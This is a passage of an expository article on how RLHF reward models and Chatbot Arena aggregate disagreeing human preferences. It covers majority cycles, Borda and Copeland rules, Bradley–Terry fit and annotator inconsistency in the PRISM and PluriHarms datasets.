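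The cycles come from asking only a few people. Suppose three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and therefore weights of 7.4, 2.7 and 1. A panel of three annotators then produces a cycle 1.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the weights are equal. A panel of a thousand would almost never produce one. The theorem keeps the panel size fixed while the number of answers grows without limit, and a single cycle anywhere among them counts as a failure, even if it involves only three mediocre answers.

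The limits on the weights are also restrictive, even though they apply to the n answers and not to the n! possible rankings. If the largest weight is 100 times the smallest and there are 10,000 answers, the chance that an annotator puts any particular answer first is at most about 1%. As the number of answers grows, this chance falls towards zero, and so does the chance of any particular complete ranking. The assumption therefore excludes a large population that mostly agrees on the best answer or on the whole ranking. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues suggest that their results cover a case in which most people choose the same ranking, but the results do not cover it when the limits are fixed and the number of answers grows.

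Suppose each annotator independently has a 90% chance of holding one common ranking and otherwise holds some other ranking. In a panel of three, at least two will hold the common ranking 97% of the time, and the majority then follows it on every pair. The chance of a cycle is therefore at most 3%, regardless of the number of answers.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be very weak. With three annotators and a largest weight ten times the smallest, the proof's explicit lower bound on the chance of a cycle reaches 50% only at about 450 million answers. The real chance is much higher than the bound, but the proof is little help in estimating how often cycles occur among the few answers annotators usually compare.

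A cycle also matters less if one answer still beats all the others. Voting theorists call that answer a Condorcet winner, and one can exist even when the answers below it form a cycle. When there is none, Nash learning from human feedback mixes several answers. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. This result matters more for training than the one about cycles, because a developer cares most about the best answers, but it depends on the same small panels and limited weights.

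### What training computes instead of a majority

When annotators disagree, training a reward model amounts to an election under a particular voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. With full rankings of three answers, this is equivalent to giving each answer 2 points for every first place and 1 for every second.

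The Borda count and majority vote can pick different winners. Liu and colleagues give an example with five annotators. Two rank the answers A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both rivals by three votes to two. But A gets 7 Borda points, C 6 and B 2, so the reward model scores A highest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation with these proportions, in which RLHF produced the answer corresponding to A with probability close to 1.

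Including B changes the winner from C to A, although no annotator ranks B first. All five annotators prefer A to B, while two prefer B to C, so A gains more points from comparisons with B than C does. Without B, C would beat A by three votes to two. A reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included.

A may still be the right choice, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank C last. A developer who wants an assistant that few people dislike might prefer A, the Borda winner. However, the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who favour C claimed to rank the answers C, B, A, then C would win with 6 points, against 5 for B and 4 for A.

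DPO, which trains the language model without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). The link is looser in practice. Companies may collect more comparisons of some kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, than of others, according to Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*. This gives some opposing answers more weight than others, which changes the voting rule.

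### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues, who proved the result about cycles, later defended RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). Although RLHF can fail to pick a Condorcet winner, they argue that it works well in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison.

If every pair of answers has exactly one label, an answer's Borda count depends only on how many other answers it beat. A Condorcet winner beat all the others, and each of them lost at least once, so the winner has the highest Borda count. If the labels form a consistent order, ranking the answers by Borda count reproduces it. The labels can still form a cycle, in which case there may be no Condorcet winner.

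This result is correct but limited, because the "majority" for each pair is a single annotator. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer to each of its eight rivals. If a different, randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the chance that this answer wins all eight comparisons is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Training finds the Condorcet winner of the labels, which will often differ from that of the population. The result also requires a label for every pair, and many datasets have only two answers per prompt. Those datasets can't contain a cycle, but they also lack the comparisons needed to determine which of several answers would beat the rest.

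For developers who do collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice before training. The scores then rank each answer by how many others a majority places below it, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example with five annotators, C beats two other answers, A beats one and B beats none, so C comes first. The drawback is that a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. Condorcet's three annotators still produce a three-way tie.

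### Hidden context

Disagreement can mislead a reward model even when there is no cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, instructions and mood.

In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to score such answers higher. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they badly need.

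Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. Suppose mentioning the grant makes the answer 10 points better for the 20% of students with low incomes and 1 point worse for everyone else. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. If the grant were worth only 2 points to the poorer students, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out. But in both cases 80% of annotators prefer the answer without the grant. The comparisons are identical, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons can get both cases right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. Developers would need information about how strongly people care, or separate scores for different groups of users.

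They also identify a condition under which pooling is harmless. If hidden context causes variation that is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for all of them, the fitted scores normally rank answers by their average value. The three dice don't meet this condition because their numbers are spread differently around the same average. Neither do answers that divide opinion, so pooling is probably safest for qualities such as clarity and riskiest for politics or humour.

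Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then had them score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

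They then trained a version that gives each answer a range of possible scores. When they cautiously judged each answer by the low end of its range, the model preferred the harmful answer only 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. This is good evidence that mixed criteria can damage a reward model, but it isn't evidence of cycles. A developer who knew which instructions each annotator had received could have trained two ordinary reward models instead.

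### Why pairs don't reveal types of annotator

Developers could train a separate reward model for each type of annotator if they knew what the types were. Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to work this out. Consider three populations:

- Half rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- Half rank the answers A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.
- Everyone chooses at random.

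In all three populations, every pair splits 50–50. But the first population needs one model that favours A and another that favours C, the second needs one that favours A and another that favours B, and the third gives a model nothing to learn.

With three answers, pairwise data provide three percentages, but describing how common each of the six rankings is takes five. With ten answers, there are 45 percentages and more than 3.6 million possible rankings. If each annotator ranks three answers at once, researchers can see the rankings in the first two populations directly. Recording who made each choice also helps, because researchers can then put each person's choices together.

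Researchers can also make assumptions about the types, for example that each follows its own Bradley–Terry model. That assumption rules out many populations, but *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that even then researchers do not fully understand when the types can be recovered.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what developers can learn by asking the same person twice and by letting people decline to choose. The table gives three possible reasons for a 50–50 split in a forced choice between two answers, assuming that people without a preference pick at random.

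| Reason for the split | Two different people disagree | One person changes their answer when asked again | People decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking annotators the same question repeatedly separates lasting disagreement from wavering and from having no preference. To separate the last two, developers also need to let annotators decline to answer. More generally, Saravanan and colleagues prove that lasting disagreement can be measured by how much more often two different people disagree than one person disagrees with themselves.

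Saravanan and colleagues' method, which they tested only on synthetic data, assumes that people choose independently each time. Someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it would look as if they had a firm preference. A refusal to choose is also ambiguous. The person may find the answers equally good, find them incomparable, or not want to judge.

### Few direct counts

Few studies have directly counted majority cycles among people judging AI answers. The reasons to expect them come mainly from proofs and simulations. For a real example, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study of a large electorate, and Xiao and colleagues give no counts from preference datasets.

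Most preference datasets can't show majority cycles because they have only two answers per prompt or one label per pair. Researchers would need at least three answers to the same prompt and several annotators for every pair. They would also need to account for cycles that arise by chance. If each annotator has a random but consistent ranking, majority preferences form a cycle in 5.6% to 8.8% of triples, depending on the number of annotators. If an odd number of annotators instead toss a coin for every pair, the figure is 25%. Careless annotators would therefore produce more majority cycles than annotators who sincerely disagree, so a high count would mean little unless researchers also knew how consistently each person answers.

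## What 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes show about a single score

People have seldom judged the same three answers often enough to reveal a cycle, but they have repeatedly compared the same language models on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two models' answers side by side, and votes that the left one is better, the right one is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Arena reports more than five million votes in total.

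The site turns these votes into a leaderboard by fitting one Bradley–Terry score per model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes recent additions to the fit, such as a correction for voters who favour the answer on the left, but each model still gets a single score. The scores therefore depend on the same product rule as a reward model's. Voters have compared many pairs of models directly, so researchers can check whether the rule holds.

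### Votes between close relatives

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues checked it on 1,799,991 votes on 129 models, which visitors cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the pairs of models by how closely the two are related. They then fitted

log-odds of A beating B = k × (s(A) − s(B)),

where s is a model's score and k measures how decisive the votes are. They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for each kind of relative. If the product rule held everywhere, k would be 1 for the relatives too.

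| Relation | Pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 (95% interval) | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, a large and a small model from Meta, are a clear example. Based on their results against the same other models, the larger one should win 60.3% of the votes between them. It won 64.7% of 7,797 votes, excluding ties, with a sampling error of only about half a percentage point.

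Bakshi and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't require fitting scores. They compared each pair's direct results with those implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. The direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones among unrelated models, almost exactly what the product rule predicts, but 1.28 times the implied ones among versions of the same model.

The effect for versions does not seem to come from the heavy testing that Arena often gives a new model just after launch, which could have distorted the comparison with its predecessor. The effect grew to 1.64 when Bakshi and colleagues dropped each model's first four weeks, and unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other showed no effect. How the researchers treated ties mattered more, because counting each tie as half a win for both sides reduced the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

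The 2025 figures come from 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Together, the figures differ significantly from 1, but there are too few votes to be confident about any single figure. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), this was still Arena's latest public release of such votes as of September 2026, so outside researchers can't yet repeat the test on current models.

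### Why near-copies are easier to tell apart

The economist Gerard Debreu predicted this kind of failure in a 1960 review of a book by Duncan Luce. His example used two recordings of the same piece. Suppose listeners choose recording A over a piece by another composer 52% of the time, and recording B over that piece 51% of the time. The product rule then predicts that A beats B 51% of the time. But if the recordings are identical except for a faint hiss on B, nearly everyone will choose A, because that choice depends only on the hiss and not on taste in composers.

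The same idea has a mathematical form. Suppose a model's appeal on a particular vote is its score plus a random amount, which depends on the prompt, the voter's taste and how well the answer happened to turn out. Two versions of one model tend to do well on the same prompts and please the same voters, so their random amounts are correlated. The shared part cancels when a voter compares them. If the random amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ,

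P(A beats B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and a score gap of 0.5, A wins 64% of the time if ρ is 0, 69% if it is 0.47, and 87% if it is 0.9. If unrelated models have no correlation, the multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The true correlations are probably higher, because unrelated models also have things in common.

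The similarity of two models' answers also predicts how decisive the votes between them are. In the 2025 data, knowing which models were related added almost nothing to the prediction once similarity of wording was included. In the 2024 data, whether the models were related still mattered after Bakshi and colleagues accounted for wording and formatting. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both datasets.

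Much of this randomness, which statisticians call correlated noise, may be real disagreement. Voters who disagree about a company's style can still agree on which of its two versions is better. The randomness may also come from prompts, because two models from one family may both be good at code and poor at poetry. The multipliers did not shrink when Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and scored every model separately on each, but topics this broad still contain very different prompts.

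They also had four AI judges choose between two or three answers to the same prompt. When they replaced an unrelated answer with a near-copy of another answer, the near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it resembled, as Debreu's argument implies. The log-odds shifted by 0.10 when they pooled all prompts, but by only 0.03 when they compared choices within each prompt, too little to distinguish from zero. Differences between prompts may therefore explain part of the near-copy effect. Alternatively, unlike answers may be partly incomparable, which would make votes between them closer to even.

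### The product rule fails, but the ranking survives

The near-copy effect can't produce a cycle. Because k is always positive, it stretches or shrinks the gap between two scores without changing which is higher. If votes follow Bakshi and colleagues' formula, the model with the higher score wins most of the votes in every pair, so one score per model ranks the models correctly, although it gives the wrong odds of one beating another.

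Correcting the odds barely changes the leaderboard. The corrected ranking has a correlation of 0.9999 with the plain one, and the average model moves by 2.2 points on a scale where 400 points means odds of ten to one. No two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the overall scores. This is good evidence that the near-copy effect does little harm to the ranking, but not evidence against cycles, because the corrected version also gives each model one score and so can't represent them.

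A better test is whether models that can represent cycles predict new votes more accurately. Bakshi and colleagues tested a general preference model, which describes each language model with several numbers and can therefore represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern. The test covered randomly chosen votes, later votes, and pairs of language models that were never compared in its training data. Plain scores, with an allowance for how often each model ties, had an average loss of about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of a unit of log loss) per vote. Assigning equal probability to a win, a loss and a tie would have given a loss of 1,099. None of the more flexible models, including the general preference model, improved on plain scores by more than 0.2 millinats overall, and they did worse than plain scores on the unseen pairs.

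This is the strongest result in favour of a single score. If large cycles were common among these language models, a method that can represent them should have gained more than 0.2, given that scores gain about 50. Small cycles among closely matched models could still exist, because representing them would improve predictions very little. A correction with six extra parameters for related models did better, gaining 0.96 on randomly chosen votes, but 0.91 of that came from predicting ties.

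There is also usually a clear best model, which is what matters most to a leaderboard's readers. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other model selected for comparison in an early Arena dataset. GPT-4 was therefore a Condorcet winner, although the full set of results didn't fit a single order.

The wrong odds matter to a company comparing a new version of its model with the old one. Bakshi and colleagues found that plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even on held-out 2024 votes. They also simulated a company that estimates its new version's advantage from votes against other models. The bias stayed at about 2.5 percentage points however many of these votes the company collected, while about 260 direct votes between the two versions brought the typical error down to 3 points. A correction learned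 from the 2024 votes did not clearly improve predictions of which model would win in the 2025 data, so collecting direct votes is a safer way to compare versions than using a better formula.

### How much of the inconsistency is sampling error

An older result makes a single score look much worse. In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues studied 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models. For every chain in which A beats B and B beats C, they checked whether the final ranking kept A, B and C in that order. The Bradley–Terry ranking did so for 77.29% of the chains, more than any of the three other methods they tried.

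Cycles account for only a small part of the other 23%. Daynauth and colleagues counted 393 cycles of three models. If every pair of the 57 models met, about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible triples were cyclic, compared with 25% if voters had tossed coins. The cyclic share would be somewhat higher if some pairs never met. Each cycle contains three chains, and a ranking can preserve at most one of them. Even if it preserved none, cycles would account for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points. In most of the other chains that the ranking fails to preserve, A also beats C, but the ranking disagrees with at least one of the majorities.

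Sampling error could easily produce many of these disagreements. One model in the data had 954 votes, or about 17 per opponent if they were spread evenly. A model with a true win rate of 55% against another will lose the majority of 17 votes about a third of the time. A Bradley–Terry ranking uses results against all opponents, so it may be right when such a majority is wrong. Daynauth and colleagues did not measure how many of the disagreements arose this way. They compared the number of cycles with the number coin tosses would produce, which shows that voters weren't choosing at random but doesn't show whether one score per model fits the votes.

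Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, made the more useful comparison, between the observed misfit and the misfit expected from sampling error alone. Xing took another Arena dataset, dropped ties, and kept 74 pairs of models with at least 100 votes each, for a total of 15,001 votes on 32 models. A single score per model could not represent 4.2% of the variation in the observed log-odds. Xing then simulated 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes per pair, in which one score per model was exactly right. In these simulations, the share that scores could not represent averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in only about one simulation in 125.

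We would expect sampling error to produce roughly 60% of the apparent misfit. The rest is probably real, but small: after a rough correction for sampling error, a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The result weakens to borderline significance (p = 0.06) when Xing counts ties as half wins.

Xing calls the remainder "cyclic", meaning that the product rule fails. The rule can fail even when the order of the models is perfectly consistent, so a cyclic remainder doesn't show that the models beat each other in a cycle. The near-copy effect would also produce such a remainder. No single group of three models stood out in Xing's analysis, so it gives no clear example of an actual cycle.

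### Limited attention as an explanation

Xing's explanation is that people notice some differences more easily than others. In the proposed model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal

η + β × (R(A) − R(B)),

where R is how good the person would find each answer after careful thought, β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is a bias such as a preference for the first answer. A vote can be close to 50–50 because the answers are about equally good. It can also be close because one is much worse in a way that takes effort to spot, such as a subtle error in fluent text. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

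A Bradley–Terry fit can rank the wrong answer first when voters notice an answer's flaws in some comparisons but not others, even if most voters pick the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but C's flaws are easy to see only next to B. As in the earlier example, A might beat both B and C with 51% of the vote, while B beats C with 99%. B's large win over C can then give it a higher score than A.

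Bakshi and colleagues object that limited attention predicts less decisive votes between near-copies, which should be hard to tell apart, while the Arena data show the opposite. This counts against a simple version of the theory, but the theory doesn't specify which pairs get attention, and when two answers share most of their wording, the few differences may be easy to find. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate attention, bias and true quality, because many combinations of the three fit the same votes. Other measurements, such as response time, might help. When 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

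### Ties and "both are bad"

Voters are more likely to declare a tie between related models, but they are also more decisive when they do pick a winner. In Bakshi and colleagues' 2023–24 data, 44% of votes between versions of one model were ties (counting both "tie" and "both are bad"), compared with 43% between sizes of one model and 35% between unrelated models. This pattern would make sense if related models often give practically the same answer and otherwise differ in one visible respect.

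The "tie" and "both are bad" buttons record different things. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that from May 2023 to August 2024, voters chose "tie" 18.7% of the time and "both are bad" 17.0% of the time. By August 2024, "both are bad" had reached 20.6% of votes, although the models had improved a great deal. On pairs of models that hadn't changed, its share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat. People were applying a higher standard without changing their minds about which model was better.

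Bradley–Terry scores can't represent that change, because only the differences between them matter. If voters become less satisfied with every model equally, the scores stay the same. One number per answer could capture the drop in satisfaction if developers also asked whether the answer was good enough, so this limitation is unrelated to cycles or incomparability.

Ordinary ties are also hard to interpret. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were ties. Voters were 37% more likely to declare a tie on prompts that an AI model rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective, while how close the two models' scores were hardly mattered. Ignoring ties when updating the scores slightly improved predictions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), however, found that ties were more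 common when the models were closely matched. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575.

Both findings may be right. The tie rate for a pair of models averages over hundreds of prompts, so the effect of how close the models are can be visible. On a single vote, the prompt matters much more. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong and a weak model will probably both get it right, and a tie suggests that the answers are equally good. On a request for a poem, a tie could equally mean that the voter found the answers incomparable, and Arena doesn't record which of the two the voter meant.

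Some newer votes contain even less information. Since May 2026, the leaderboard has included comparisons that Arena inserts into ordinary chats. Arena leaves out a comparison if the user skips the choice, so every vote it counts from this source has a winner.

### Model scores and answer scores

A reward model scores one answer to one prompt, while Arena scores a language model across all the prompts its visitors submit. As the nontransitive dice example showed, win rates between language models can form a cycle even when the individual answers all follow one scale. Cycles on individual prompts can also cancel out in the win rates. If voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A on half of the prompts, and have the opposite preferences on the other half, every pair of models will split 50–50. The leaderboard would look consistent even though no score could describe the judgments on any of the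 prompts.

Arena also pools votes from many kinds of people. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups of Arena votes can favour opposite models in the same pair. The public ranking can therefore be consistent even when voters disagree a good deal, and it needn't match any particular group's ranking.

Bakshi and colleagues also looked for the near-copy effect in reward-model data. They used 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, many between two summaries by the same language model. Votes on these pairs were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but only 1.02 times in the part of the data meant for training, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They consider the result inconclusive. If the effect exists in such data, a reward model trained on it would understate the differences between a language model's own answers, which are the answers that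 reinforcement learning selects among.

The Arena results are hard to explain mainly because each visitor judges a given pair of answers only once, so the votes can't distinguish lasting disagreement between visitors from wavering by individuals. Finding a cycle in one person's preferences would require that person to compare three answers to the same prompt in every combination, which visitors don't do. Arena can provide good evidence about how the public ranks language models, but almost none about whether individual voters have consistent preferences.

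## People who judge the same answer twice: the PRISM and PluriHarms data

Chatbot Arena's votes can't show how often individual people change their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same thing twice. They concluded that annotators' answers often don't reflect any preference. If they are right, noise could explain much of the inconsistency in training data, without cyclic preferences or conflicting values.

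### Answers from people without opinions

The idea of non-attitudes comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many of them seemed to have no opinion for the survey to measure, and researchers call the answers people give in such cases non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change greatly when "I don't know" is an option.

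The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. They respond to real features of the options, but a different wording or setting can make them think of different features. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

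Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas into four categories. A non-attitude contains no information about what the annotator values. A constructed preference contains some, but may not carry over to another context. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if these are still somewhat unsettled. They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, fix faulty tasks, and train on genuine preferences.

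### Two datasets and a 15-point gap

In the first dataset, PRISM, 1,500 people talked to 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Each participant typed a prompt, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn.

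*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants judged requests to an AI system, not its answers.

Neither dataset was designed to retest people, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had happened to rate two similar items. They identified these pairs with software that measures text similarity, and called a pair inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

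They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but this figure probably comes from a different pool. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to six pairs of answers each, or at most 48,066 pairs. The larger pool is close to that maximum, so it may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt, which a person can rate differently without being inconsistent.

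Ghafouri and colleagues kept 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, those in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The two ratings in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers then sorted the pairs into their four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
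| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | "Is Kanye a good role model?", answered neutrally | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A question, answered by repeating it word for word | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | 1 (2%) | A claim about people who lead insurrections, answered with agreement | 63 and 85 |

They argue that no real preference could explain rating the same polite greeting at both ends of the scale. But a reader could reasonably find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

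### What the 44 cases can show

All 44 cases were selected because their ratings differed. People with firm preferences usually give similar ratings both times, so most of their answers are left out. The 2% therefore doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare, and the 57% isn't the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. To estimate how often people contradict themselves, we would need to know how many exact repeats got similar ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues don't report.

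The sorting was also a matter of judgment. The researchers coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether standards of evaluation conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They then chose a category without a fixed rule and report no check on whether independent coders would agree. They point out that they classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but this is weak support for the categories because generic content was one of their reasons for calling something a non-attitude. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

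Some of the repeated ratings may not come from separate occasions. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, such as "Do you want to change the topic?" during a discussion of slavery, where one person rated the same reply 90 and 59. At that stage, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together, so if the model wrote the same text twice, the participant would have rated identical answers side by side. Bakshi and colleagues found that identical answers did sometimes appear together, on 25 opening screens where two versions of Anthropic's Claude had given the same text.

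The slider is another possible cause of the inconsistent ratings. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of ratings at exactly 50, which they attribute to participants not moving the slider. One of the three "Hello" ratings is a 50, and so is one rating in at least three of the other published examples. A participant who saw the same answer twice might have rated one copy and ignored the other. A developer could fix that kind of noise with a better interface, and it would not be evidence about whether people have opinions.

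### Seven pairs of prompts

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the evidence depends on similar prompts. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and, for the rest, which prompt was more harmful.

In four of the seven pairs, that researcher expected the ratings to differ. For example, one of the two prompts about cruelty to a cat asks for more graphic detail than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the person rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have. Counting those cases as consistent lowers the inconsistent share from 36% to 20%.

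The other three pairs are a better test of whether wording affects judgment. In 17% of these cases, one person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, a participant gave 100 to one request for help with running a nuclear reactor dangerously and 0 to another. The first mentions overriding control systems and ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximising power and suppressing automatic shutdown. Participants as a group also rated the first about 15 points higher, which random answers wouldn't produce. They may have been swayed by the wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or have seen a real difference that the researcher missed.

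Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain these results. One of the three pairs consists of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied and what degrees they hold. Only 5% of participants rated these two questions more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor prompts and 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in an app. If 5% is roughly how often people slip or misuse the scale, most of the large gaps on the technical prompts have another cause.

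### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collecting more data doesn't average out the noise from less consistent annotators, as it does ordinary noise, because these annotators also see less harm. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the other half. The paper also reports that filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

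However, this result is based on ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated or near-identical items. Ghafouri and colleagues had AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. They then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio well above 1 as a sign of pronounced instability.

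Suppose there are two themes, each with a mild prompt and a severe one. One annotator rates both prompts in the first theme 90 and both in the second 30. Another rates each mild prompt 20 and each severe one 80. The first annotator's ratio is 0 and the second's is 1.5, so the second looks unstable. But the second may give the same ratings every time, and only the second distinguishes mild from severe requests. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so the measure may count noticing those differences as instability. Annotators who treat whole topics as dangerous would look consistent and report more harm, which could explain the 13-point gap.

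The 18.6% figure doesn't match the details in the appendix either. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to add the results of these two opposite filters, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily, and the analysis doesn't compare these results with removing half of the annotators at random. Inconsistency and leniency may still be linked in the data, but this analysis doesn't establish that they are.

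### Repeating comparisons instead of ratings

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which can be stable even when ratings aren't. Suppose someone rates two answers 87 and 70 one day, and 54 and 40 on a day when they feel less generous. Both ratings fall by at least 30 points, but the person still prefers the first answer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct retest of people's judgments of AI answers. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer much better and 58.6%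 when they had rated it slightly better.

With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. If we ignore that and treat each change as a random error, the formula from Birnbaum's true-and-error model gives an error rate of 20%, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 is 32%.

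Errors at that rate don't rule out a single score, since the preferred answer wins 80% of the time and more data would reveal the order. But the errors would create many false cycles. A person whose true order is A, B, C and who errs independently on 20% of comparisons will produce a cycle in 16% of triples.

The larger retests use moral choices instead of AI answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In the second of two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order each time.

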